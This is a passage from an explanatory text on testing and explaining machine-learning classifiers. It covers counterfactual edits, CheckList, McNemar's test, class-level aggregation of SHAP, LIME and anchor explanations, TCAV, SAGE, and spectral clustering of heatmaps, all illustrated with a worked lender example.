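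A model might also score lower on the edited items because they are harder. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets and did almost as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals (93.9% against 94.3%). On Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a text refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's drop may reflect harder questions.

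### CheckList's three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, which adapts methods from software testing. The tester lists capabilities that a task requires, such as handling names or negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the output, such as swapping one place name for another. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should change the output only in a certain direction, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests compare the model's outputs before and after the edit, so they don't need labeled data.

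In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested three companies' commercial services for judging whether a text is positive or negative. The failure rates, in percent, included these:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences such as "The food is not poor" | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
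| Add a negative phrase | Directional expectation | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

Invariance tests are the most useful of the three for finding out which features drive a model, because a failure shows directly that the output depends on something irrelevant, here the name of a place. A failed minimum functionality test shows that the model made an error but not why. It can still reveal weaknesses that don't show up in existing data. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film reviews containing a negation in a standard test set, yet it failed 84.8% of the tests built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

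The models in these three papers are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the test designs are still in use. For example, *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to large language models. Software can now write many such tests automatically.

### Counterfactual images

Photographs are harder to edit than sentences, so researchers use image generators to find the smallest realistic-looking change that alters the classifier's prediction. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a common approach based on a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. The software computes which change would push the classifier towards the other category, passes that change through the generator to suppress whatever would look unnatural, and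 repeats both steps until the prediction flips.

Someone who knows the subject then compares the two pictures. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) calls the edited picture a true counterfactual if the edit changed the feature that properly defines the category, and a false one if it changed something else. A false counterfactual exposes a shortcut even if nobody suspected it beforehand.

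*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports several examples of software editing images to change a classifier's answer. To turn "serious" into "smiling", the software altered a copyright tag that the researchers had linked to smiling in the training data. It removed make-up to change "blond" to "not blond", and added make-up to do the reverse. A third classifier sorted follicles in images of rat ovaries into an early and a later stage. Biologists tell the stages apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but the software changed the size of the follicle. In the 1,507 images, a rule based on size alone would have been right 82% of the time. A heat map of important pixels could easily have failed to reveal the role of size, since it shows where a classifier responds but not whether it responds to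 size.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

Suppose a tester pastes a source tag into 200 photographs and records whether a classifier answers "horse" before and after. The numbers are invented.

| | With tag: horse | With tag: not horse |
|---|---|---|
| **Without tag: horse** | 70 | 4 |
| **Without tag: not horse** | 26 | 100 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes, which here is (26 + 4)/200 = 15%. The mean paired change is the average of the edited output minus the original output. If "horse" counts as 1 and "not horse" as 0, it is (26 − 4)/200 = +0.11, so the tag raises the share of "horse" answers by 11 percentage points. Calculating the mean paired change from the classifier's scores also shows effects too small to flip a decision.

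McNemar's test checks whether a net change could be due to chance in the choice of photographs. It ignores the 170 pairs that didn't flip. If the tag had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (26 − 4)² / 30 ≈ 16.1

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and a value this high less than once in 10,000. With few flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

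If 15 photographs had flipped each way, the flip rate would still be 15%, but the mean change and McNemar's statistic would both be zero. McNemar's test detects a net shift in one direction, and a model can rely on a feature without producing such a shift. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a single flip proves that the output depends on the edit. Other models need a control, such as the flip rate when nothing changes or when the edit is irrelevant. CheckList reduces the problem by counting an invariance failure only if the decision changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.

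McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs, but a thousand sentences from one template are closer to one repeated observation than to a thousand separate ones. Among the HANS templates for simple word overlap, BERT scored 39% on one and 0% on another, so the number of templates matters more than the number of sentences.

### Testing the lender's model

The refused application scored 2, and the threshold is 3. Changing the route (*T* from 1 to 0) raises the score to 4, and changing the borrowing history (*G* from 0 to 1) raises it to 6, so either edit alone reverses the decision. "Because you applied online" and "because you are a repeat borrower" are therefore equally correct explanations, although only the first tells the applicant what to do differently. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, compare this kind of situation to an election that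 a candidate lost by 10,000 votes when several issues each lost her more votes than that, so no single issue is the reason.

To test the model as a whole, we can switch each feature from 0 to 1 for every combination of the other two features, which gives four pairs of applications per feature.

| Feature switched from 0 to 1 | Changes in score | Mean change | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
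| High income | +4, +4, +4, +4 | +4 | 3 of 4, all to "approve" |
| Applied online | −2, +2, −2, +2 | 0 | 1 of 4, to "refuse" |
| First-time borrower | 0, +4, 0, +4 | +2 | 1 of 4, to "approve" |

Applying online changes the score in every pair, but the mean change is zero because the 2-point bonus for first-time borrowers cancels the 2-point penalty for repeat borrowers. The only decision that changes is an approval that becomes a refusal, because the penalty pushes that application below the threshold. The bonus never lifts a refused application above it. Anyone who looked only at the mean would miss this effect. With 100 pairs of each type, McNemar's statistic would be 100, but the mean change in score would still be zero.

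### Edits that change two things at once

A tester can change one column of a lender's table and leave the rest alone, but an edit to text or an image usually changes more than one feature. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet also makes it longer. Experts who turned negative film reviews into positive ones often rewrote several phrases, so a changed prediction doesn't show which phrase was responsible. Image generators may change several features at once because they learn from pictures in which those features appear together.

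The usual remedy is a control edit, such as a neutral phrase of the same length. It also helps to swap the features that might matter. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a question-answering model. If the text is "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and the question is "Who is a doctor?", a model may fail because it handles negation badly or because it associates doctors with men. The model wrongly picked the man in 89.1% of such texts. When the researchers swapped the male and female names, it wrongly picked the woman in only 3.2%. With "secretary" instead of "doctor", the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly picked the man in 4.0% of texts and the woman in 60.5%. The grammar was the same throughout, so trouble with negation can't explain the difference.

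### Inputs that could not occur

Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed can produce an off-distribution input, one unlike any that real data would contain. Mase and colleagues give examples such as people who finished school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is lower than their diastolic. Training didn't determine how the model should respond to such inputs, so its response may be arbitrary.

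Testing a model on impossible inputs can be misleading. Mase and colleagues give the example of a model that takes three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 only if the first two are "yes" and the third is "no". If that combination is impossible, the model outputs 0 for every real input. But if a tester takes an input with three "yes" values and changes the third to "no", the output changes to 1, which reveals a dependence that will never affect anyone. Tests on artificial inputs can also miss a dependence that does affect people. Mase and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can treat real people unfairly and still appear fair when tested with LIME and SHAP, because it behaves differently on the artificial inputs these tools create.

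One response is to use only real data, as nearest unlike neighbours and Mase and colleagues' cohort Shapley do. But two real inputs usually differ in several features, which brings back the problem of edits that change two things at once. Contrast sets are a compromise, because they stay close to real test items and experts check that the edited items make sense.

It seems wrong to dismiss every unusual input. A cow on a beach may be absent from the training data, but a camera may well encounter one, so a failure there matters. An impossible blood pressure is different because no patient could have it. But someone has to decide which inputs could occur, and Mase and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to tell exactly where a distribution ends.

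### Changes that reveal no meaningful feature

Many image classifiers change their prediction after tiny, barely visible adjustments to many pixels. A search for the smallest change that flips a prediction tends to find these adversarial changes. They show that the output depends on the adjusted pixels, but they don't identify a feature that anyone could name or fix.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that requiring realistic pictures is not enough to prevent this, because classifiers also have small irregularities among realistic images. A search can exploit these without changing any feature that matters more generally. Their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) therefore trains a copy of the classifier whose output varies more smoothly, and uses the copy to guide the search until the original classifier changes its prediction. SCE also restores the original pixels in parts of the picture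 that don't need to change. It prevents later edits from changing a feature that an earlier edit changed, as Delzer and Bender also describe, so that the search can find a second shortcut.

The choice of generator makes a large difference. Bender, Delzer and colleagues used counterfactual images, with corrected labels, to retrain a classifier that detected cancer in tissue samples but relied partly on which hospital had supplied them. Average accuracy across the four combinations of diagnosis and hospital was 55.3% before retraining. It rose to 78.7% with SCE's images, and was 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8% with images from three other generators. The comparison comes from SCE's developers, but it suggests that a tester may miss a strong shortcut because the generator is poor.

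### Features nobody thought to test

A written test can only cover features that occurred to its writer. To measure how much a list of capabilities helps, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help covered 3.2 capabilities on average and found 2.2 serious bugs. Those with the list covered 7.5 and found 5.5, and those who also had templates covered 7.8 and found 6.2. With six people in each group the exact figures are uncertain, but the benefit of the list is large. Experience doesn't replace the list either. The Microsoft team behind one of the commercial services had already tested its model extensively, and still found many new bugs in a session of about five hours.

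Counterfactual images partly avoid this problem because the search for them relies on the classifier rather than on the tester's guesses. A person still has to recognise what changed in the image, which can be hard in a specialised field.

Passing a test is weak evidence. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that they can show that a model gets the cases around an item wrong, but never that it gets all of them right. Even if a model passes all 200 cases that test a feature, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and that limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the 200.

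## Averaging explanations over a class

Each explanation of a prediction scores every feature, so averaging the explanations of many predictions ranks all the features without requiring researchers to guess which ones to test. Class-level aggregation averages the explanations for inputs in one category. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that scientists often simply aggregate the scores of single predictions to learn about a model as a whole. But every average loses some information, and the method of calculation determines which information is lost.

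### Signed means, absolute means and top-*k* shares

Let φ*ᵢⱼ* be the score of feature *j* in the explanation of input *i*, and let the class contain *n* inputs. Three common summaries are

signed mean of *j* = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* φ*ᵢⱼ*

absolute mean of *j* = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* |φ*ᵢⱼ*|

top-*k* share of *j* = (1/*n*) × (number of inputs where |φ*ᵢⱼ*| is among the *k* largest)

The signed mean hides effects that cancel. If a feature adds 3 points for half the class and subtracts 3 for the other half, its signed mean is 0, the same as for a feature the model doesn't use.

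That feature has an absolute mean of 3, the same as a feature that adds 3 points for every input. *φ-Table* (2025) proves that a feature can have a positive absolute mean even when the best straight-line fit to the model's outputs gives it a slope of zero. Body temperature could behave like this in a model of medical risk, because both very low and very high values are dangerous.

The absolute mean also mixes up how large an effect is with how common it is. In a class of 100 inputs, a feature that moves only one score, by 10 points, has the same absolute mean as a feature that moves every score by 0.1. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) found rare but large effects in a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 people. Some medical measurements had low average importance but were extremely important for a few individuals, and these rare effects always raised the predicted risk. A plot with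 one dot per person shows these effects, which a bar chart of averages hides.

The top-*k* share is easy to understand, and a few extreme scores can't distort it. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) explained a network that separates poisonous mushrooms from harmless ones. For 74% of the samples, a feature called "population" was among the top five in the typical explanation for the sample's group of similar cases. However, the share doesn't measure how large a feature's scores are, and a feature that always ranks sixth has a top-five share of zero, the same as one the network never uses.

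It seems best to report several summaries together. For SHAP values, *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports the absolute mean, the correlation between a feature's value and its SHAP value (which indicates direction), and the average of the feature's rank within each input.

### The lender's approved class

The three approved combinations have these SHAP values, calculated as before with marginal sampling over all eight:

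| Approved application | High income | Applied online | First-time borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other route, repeat borrower | +2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Other route, first-time borrower | +2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Online, first-time borrower | +2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| **Signed mean** | +2 | +0.17 | +0.5 |
| **Absolute mean** | 2 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

A SHAP value measures the contribution of whatever value the feature has, and two of the three approved applicants did not apply online. The +0.5 in the top row is the contribution of using another route. The edits to single features showed that applying online would have turned this approval into a refusal. The signed mean of +0.17 for the approved class therefore does not mean that applying online helps.

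The refused application has a value of −0.5 for the route, which would have been a warning, but it isn't in the average because the model refused it. Any average over approved cases leaves out the cases where a feature counted against approval strongly enough to change the decision.

The route's absolute mean of 0.5 shows that it affects the approved applications, but it still ranks last by this measure. The top-1 share is 100% for income and 0% for the other two features. None of these numbers shows that borrowing history determines whether applying online helps or hurts.

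Over all eight combinations, the signed mean is zero for every feature, even income. This is because the expected output, averaged over the whole dataset, is the same however many features are known, so revealing one more doesn't change it on average. With conditional sampling this holds for every model, and with marginal sampling it holds whenever the features are independent. A signed mean can therefore be informative for part of the data, such as a class, even when it has to be zero for the whole. The absolute means over the same eight combinations are 2 for income, 0.5 for applying online and 1 for being a first-time borrower. Whether a feature with a small absolute mean can safely be dropped is a separate mathematical question.

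### Which inputs belong to the class

"The approved class" could also mean the applicants whom the model should approve. If all high-income applicants would repay and nobody else would, the signed means depend heavily on how one defines the class.

| Inputs averaged | Number | High income | Applied online | First-time borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model approves them | 3 | +2 | +0.17 | +0.5 |
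| They would repay | 4 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| They would repay, but the model refuses them | 1 | +2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Grouping by predicted label shows which features accompany a decision, while grouping by true label shows how the model treats everyone who belongs in the category, including those it misclassifies. In this example, the one wrong refusal cancels the positive scores of the approved applicants, and only the average over errors shows what caused the mistake.

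The two groupings are nearly identical for a very accurate model, but for other models the choice can change the ranking. For misclassified inputs, one also has to decide which output to explain. If a classifier mistakes a horse for a car, the features that raised the "car" score may not be the ones that lowered the "horse" score.

### Submodular pick

Instead of an average, one can show people a few explanations that represent the rest, as Ribeiro and colleagues do with their procedure for choosing cases, called submodular pick. It collects the sizes of all the scores in a table *W*, with one row per input and one column per feature, and computes an importance for each feature:

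*Iⱼ* = √( Σ*ᵢ* |*Wᵢⱼ*| )

The coverage of a set of inputs is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Starting from an empty set, the procedure repeatedly adds the input that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number of explanations a person is willing to read. If it has already picked a newsgroup post whose explanation contains "Posting" and "Host", another post whose explanation contains only those words adds no coverage, so it picks a post with new words in its explanation instead.

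Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this step-by-step method always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best coverage. The guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that an input never adds more coverage when chosen later than it would have if chosen earlier.

A feature counts as covered if it appears at all, whatever the size or sign of its score. This suits LIME, which can limit each explanation to a few words. It works badly for the lender's SHAP values, which are never zero, so any one application covers all three features. Further picks are then arbitrary, and a reader might never see the refused high-income applicant.

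Ibrahim and colleagues object that submodular pick doesn't show how many inputs each chosen explanation represents. Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, count inputs instead of features. Each local explanation is a simple model that applies within a certain distance of one input. They choose a limited number of these to cover as many inputs as possible, requiring each to match the original model on a minimum share of the inputs in its range. On medical data with several categories, their explanations matched the model about 90% of the time but covered only 40% to 50% of the inputs. Existing methods that explain the whole model at once covered all the inputs but matched the model only 70% of the time.

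### Three rules for ranking words

Explanations for text are hard to aggregate because common words occur in nearly every document and most other words occur in very few. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) compared three ways of turning LIME scores into one ranking of words.

The first rule uses the importance *Iⱼ* from submodular pick. The second is the average size of a word's score over the documents where the score isn't zero. The third, which they call homogeneity-weighted importance, multiplies *Iⱼ* by a factor that is 1 for words whose scores are the most concentrated in one class and 0 for those whose scores are the most evenly spread. The factor comes from the entropy of the word's importance across classes:

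*Hⱼ* = −Σ*_c* *p_cⱼ* log *p_cⱼ*

factor = 1 − (*Hⱼ* − *H*_min) / (*H*_max − *H*_min)

Here *p_cⱼ* is the share of word *j*'s importance that comes from class *c*, and *H*_min and *H*_max are the lowest and highest entropy of any word. With invented numbers, each rule puts a different word first:

| Word | Documents | Size of each score | LIME importance | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
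| "the" (evenly spread over classes) | 400 | 0.01 | **2.00** | 0.01 | 0 |
| "refund" (one class) | 4 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.50 | **1.41** |
| "teapot" (one class) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.77 | **0.60** | 0.77 |

The study tested the rules on two neural networks. One classified review sentences as positive or negative with 85% accuracy, and the other sorted posts into 20 newsgroups with about 75% accuracy. The researchers deleted words from each document in ranked order, up to 20 per sentence and 50 per post, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A good ranking should make this probability fall quickly.

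LIME importance did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and its first few deletions had no more effect than random ones. This is a poor result for a ranking, but Ribeiro and colleagues designed the formula for choosing examples. The other two rules did much better. The average was slightly ahead on the review sentences, and the homogeneity-weighted rule was ahead by a larger margin on the newsgroups.

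van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains the difference. With two classes, evidence against "positive" is evidence for "negative", so every explanation is informative about both. With 20 classes, an explanation covers only the predicted one. A word that is decisive for hockey posts gets low scores when it turns up in other groups, and these pull its average down. The homogeneity-weighted rule handles this better because it rewards words whose importance comes mostly from one class. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the two tasks also differed in document length, amount of data and type of network.

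### Anchors collected from many documents

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) aggregates anchors instead of LIME scores. Each anchor here is a single word that keeps the prediction the same when the other words are replaced. For each word *w* in the documents that the model assigns to a class, *A*⁺(*w*) is the number of occurrences that are anchors, and *A*⁻(*w*) is the number that are not.

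The anchor software makes mistakes. Adding up anchors favours words like "the", which are so common that they collect many false ones. Dividing by the number of occurrences favours rare words, since a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets a perfect score. To correct for both, Mor and colleagues assume that a fraction α of anchors are genuine and that the rest are ordinary words picked up by mistake. If *q*(*w*) is the share of *w* among genuine anchors and *p*(*w*) is its share among non-anchors, then

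share of *w* among all anchors = α*q*(*w*) + (1 − α)*p*(*w*)

Solving for *q* gives the corrected score:

*q*(*w*) = (1/α) × *A*⁺(*w*)/Σ*A*⁺ − (1/α − 1) × *A*⁻(*w*)/Σ*A*⁻

With α set to 0.5, the score is twice the word's share of anchors, minus its share of non-anchors. Suppose a class has 100 anchors and 10,000 other occurrences. If "the" accounts for 4 anchors and 700 others, it gets 0.08 − 0.07 = 0.01. "Broke", with 4 anchors and 6 others, gets about 0.079. "Teapot", which occurs once, as an anchor, gets 0.02. Ranking words by their number of anchors would tie "the" with "broke", and ranking them by the average would put "teapot" first.

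Real data showed the same pattern. For toy reviews that a classifier labeled as not spam, the average ranked "narrower", "tipping" and "expanding" at the top. The square root of the anchor count put "it" and "the" in its top four. The corrected score also ranked some common words highly, such as "not" and "but", though "disappointment" and "broke" came directly after them.

When Mor and colleagues deleted the top 20 words, the average did worst. This seems to contradict the 2019 study, but the tests differ. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the same number of words from every document, while Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 listed words wherever they occurred. Deleting 20 rare words leaves most documents unchanged, so this test penalises rules that rank such words highly. The corrected score did about as well as the square root of the anchor count, and the main argument for it is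 that its word lists are more informative.

Mor and colleagues also tested individual words from the lists. When they added the sentence "I was a bit disappointed with this game's performance" to toy reviews labelled as spam, accuracy fell by 32%. With "unsatisfied" instead of "disappointed", it fell by only 2%. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on the word "disappointed", but the researchers wrote the sentences by hand, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

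### Averaging heatmaps

Averaging heatmaps works only if a position means the same thing in each image. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next, whereas a word is the same feature in every document. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) explains that researchers can average heatmaps of brain scans once they have aligned the scans so that each region is in roughly the same place.

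If the images aren't aligned, the average heatmap is biased towards features with a fixed position. A source tag that is always in the same corner stands out, while the relevance on the horses' heads is spread over the whole frame because their positions vary. So an unaligned average can reveal the tag, but it can't show that the classifier relies only on the tag.

*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) measured the benefit of alignment for faces. Its method covers one small patch of a face at a time, records how the model's output changes, and transfers the results to a standard three-dimensional face before averaging. The paper compared this with averaging unaligned photographs and with lining up a few key points on each face. Using the standard face gave the most accurate maps, as measured by how much the model's confidence fell when the researchers darkened the highlighted areas.

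The averaged map for a gender classifier highlighted the corners of the eyes, a pattern that was not apparent from single maps. The researchers suspected eye make-up, because the training photographs showed celebrities. They ran the model on a few photographs of people with and without it. The model's confidence in "male" always fell when men wore make-up, sometimes enough to reverse the classification.

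Cropping each picture to the object is a rougher kind of alignment. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) used this method and found that the upper body mattered most for detecting people. The average for giraffes, though, combined animals facing left and right into an image that matched no real picture. Sorting the heatmaps into groups before averaging can avoid this.

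When objects appear in different positions, one can ignore position. *Less is More* (2024) compares heatmaps by the network units they correspond to, so similar visual features match wherever they appear.

### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, avoid the alignment problem by scoring concepts that a person can name. Their method is called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. The software records how the units in one layer of the network respond to each picture and trains a linear classifier on these responses to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, towards the striped pictures, represents the concept.

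For each zebra picture, the software then calculates *S*(*x*), the rate at which the zebra score changes as the responses move in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the score rises:

TCAV = (number of *x* in the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of *x* in the class)

The class consists of all pictures whose true label is "zebra". Even a random set of pictures defines a direction, so the user repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and checks whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. Although "dotted" had scored high for zebras in one layer, this check rejected it. In two widely used networks, the concepts that passed included stripes for zebras, red for fire engines and, more troublingly, "female" for aprons.

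Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they knew roughly what the networks relied on. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different rate of wrong captions for each network. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see how much each network depended on the captions. All four relied mainly on the image to recognize cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores closely followed that variation.

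TCAV counts the direction of each effect but not its size, so opposite effects can cancel, as they do in a signed mean. In the lender's model, a small increase in *T* would raise the score for first-time borrowers and lower it for repeat borrowers. An equivalent calculation gives 2/3 for the approved class and 0.5 over all eight combinations. TCAV's check treats 0.5 as no relation, although the route affects every score. The method also needs access to the network's internals, and it scores only the concepts that someone chooses to test.

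### SAGE

Averages of SHAP values describe what moves a model's output, whether or not the movement makes it more accurate. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, measure accuracy instead. Their method, SAGE, starts from a loss, a number that is larger the further a prediction is from the truth. For a set *S* of known features,

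*v*(*S*) = (average loss when no features are known) − (average loss when only *S* is known)

SAGE divides the total reduction in loss among the features with the same formula that SHAP uses to divide an output. The result equals the average of the SHAP values of the loss, so in a sense SAGE is also an average of single explanations. A positive SAGE value always means that the feature improves predictions. Calculating SAGE directly takes 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than explaining every input first and averaging the results.

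The difference appears in the lender's model if its score forecasts an amount and the loss is squared error. In the last row, the correct amount is 4 for high-income applicants and 0 for everyone else.

| Measure, over all eight combinations | High income | Applied online | First-time borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute mean of SHAP values | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SAGE, if the model's score is always correct | +4 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
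| SAGE, if only income matters in reality | +4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The model and its reliance on the application route are the same in every row. The negative values in the last row mean that this reliance makes the forecasts worse there. A SAGE value near zero can mean either that the model ignores the feature or that relying on it helps and hurts equally. A shortcut that works throughout the test data gets a high positive value, just like a legitimate feature.

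SAGE is therefore better suited to finding features that have stopped working. Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the test data of a bank's marketing model, and the SAGE value for the month fell sharply. *Explainable AI for Trees* had earlier used SHAP values of the loss in a similar way, after swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through hospital data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the values for one of the rooms changed clearly when it began.

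Covert and colleagues compared SAGE with four other methods on five datasets. They retrained models on thousands of feature subsets and checked whether the sum of a subset's scores predicted the retrained model's loss. SAGE came first or close to first on every dataset, but the comparison did not include the absolute mean of SHAP values, so it doesn't show whether SAGE works better than that measure.

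Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional sampling but use marginal sampling in practice. With marginal sampling, a sensitive feature such as race can score zero even if the model depends on postcodes correlated with it.

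## Splitting a class into groups with different reasons

An average describes a class accurately only if the feature has a similar effect on the model's output for every member. In the lender's model, applying online has a SHAP value of +0.5 for first-time borrowers and −0.5 for repeat borrowers. The two groups of online applicants are the same size, so their overall average is 0, which is wrong for every applicant. Averaging the groups separately gives the correct values, +0.5 and −0.5.

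Mase and colleagues report a similar case in real data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. They calculated how much race contributed to the difference between actual and predicted reoffending for 5,278 defendants in Florida. The contribution averaged −0.001 over all men, but +0.058 for White men and −0.037 for Black men. Race was therefore associated with more reoffending than COMPAS predicted among White men and less among Black men.

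The groups in that case were obvious in advance, but a class of photographs may contain groups that nobody knows about. Several methods therefore search for groups in the explanations.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average heatmap highlights only the centre of the picture. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), sorts the heatmaps of a class into clusters:

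1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in the class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size, such as 20 × 20, by adding up the relevance in each cell of a grid.
3. Link each heatmap to its *k* most similar heatmaps, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of pictures. Let *wᵢⱼ* be 1 if heatmaps *i* and *j* have a link and 0 if not.
4. Form the Laplacian matrix *L* = *D* − *W*. Here *W* contains the *wᵢⱼ*, and *D* has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
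5. Sort the eigenvalues of *L* from the smallest up and look for a sudden jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of clusters.
6. Assign the heatmaps to clusters by running a standard clustering algorithm on the eigenvectors, and inspect each cluster.

An eigenvalue of *L* is a number λ for which some non-zero vector *v*, the eigenvector, satisfies *Lv* = λ*v*. The vector gives each heatmap a number, and

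*v*ᵀ*Lv* = Σ (*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*)², summed over all links

This sum is zero only if every pair of linked heatmaps has the same number. If the graph consists of separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, so there is one zero eigenvalue per piece. If a few links connect the pieces, all but one of the zero eigenvalues become small positive numbers.

For example, six heatmaps might form two triangles, with each heatmap linked to the other two in its triangle. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second one indicates two clusters. Adding one link between the triangles changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56, which still indicate two clusters. In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues adjust the matrix for the number of links, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

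The eigengap works best when a classifier's strategies are distinct. In a simulation with four groups of points, the gap was clear when the groups overlapped slightly but vanished when they overlapped heavily. In one real class, a classifier's dependence on plain backgrounds showed more clearly in a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps than in the eigenvalues.

SpRAy clusters heatmaps rather than pictures, and the choice affects the result. For one set of horse photographs, one classifier's heatmaps formed several well-separated clusters, while a second classifier's heatmaps and the photographs themselves each formed only one. The clusters therefore reflected how the first classifier worked, not just how the photographs looked.

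SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it has the same weakness as averaging unaligned heatmaps. It put portrait and landscape photographs with the same source tag into two clusters, although the classifier relied on the tag in both. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results. Rare strategies are a more serious problem. With 1,000 pictures, *k* is about 7, so if a model uses a shortcut in only five of them, each of those five heatmaps must link to others outside the group, and the five can't form a separate piece of the graph.

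Someone also has to read the eigenvalues of every class, which is feasible for 20 classes but not for a dataset with hundreds. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore rank classes automatically by how separable their clusters are. They use Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter within them. In one dimension, with μ as the overall mean and μ*ₖ* as the mean of cluster *k*,

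between = Σ*ₖ* (μ*ₖ* − μ)²

within = Σ*ₖ* Σ*ᵢ* (*xᵢ* − μ*ₖ*)², where *i* runs over the members of cluster *k*

If the values 0, 1, 9 and 10 form two pairs, the scatter is 40.5 between clusters and 1 within them. For 0, 4, 6 and 10 it is 18 and 16, so the pairs are much less distinct. Because the right number of clusters is unknown, the method tries several clusterings and averages their separability scores *R*:

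τ = (1/number of clusterings) × Σ *R*(clustering)

An auditor then starts with the classes that have the highest τ. A high τ means that the heatmaps for some members of a class differ greatly from those for others. The difference may be harmless, as with ships with and without sails. A low τ doesn't rule out a problem, because if the model uses the same shortcut for every picture in a class, the heatmaps all look alike and don't form separate groups.

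### Recalculating explanations within each group

SHAP values and LIME scores depend on the inputs chosen for comparison, unlike the explanations that SpRAy clusters. For the refused applicant, the SHAP value of applying online changes from −0.5 to −1 if the comparison includes only repeat borrowers.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, build a method around this observation. They want the explanation of a cohort to have five properties:

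- Generalizability: the explanations of the members are close to the cohort's average.
- Conciseness: there are few cohorts.
- Disjoint cohorts: each cohort occupies its own region of the input space, since otherwise it is hard to describe.
- Locality: if two models behave identically inside a cohort, its explanation is the same for both, however they behave elsewhere.
- Stability: the cohorts and their explanations change little if the method runs again or the data change slightly.

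The first two conflict, because smaller cohorts are more uniform but more numerous. CohEx looks for the cohorts that minimise

(1/*n*) Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₓ* ‖*wⱼ*(*x*) − *eⱼ*‖² + λ √( max(*k* − *k*\*, 0) / *n* )

The inner sum covers the inputs *x* in cohort *j*. The explanation *wⱼ*(*x*) uses only that cohort for comparison, *eⱼ* is the cohort's average explanation, and *n* is the number of inputs. The second term penalises having more cohorts (*k*) than the user wanted (*k*\*).

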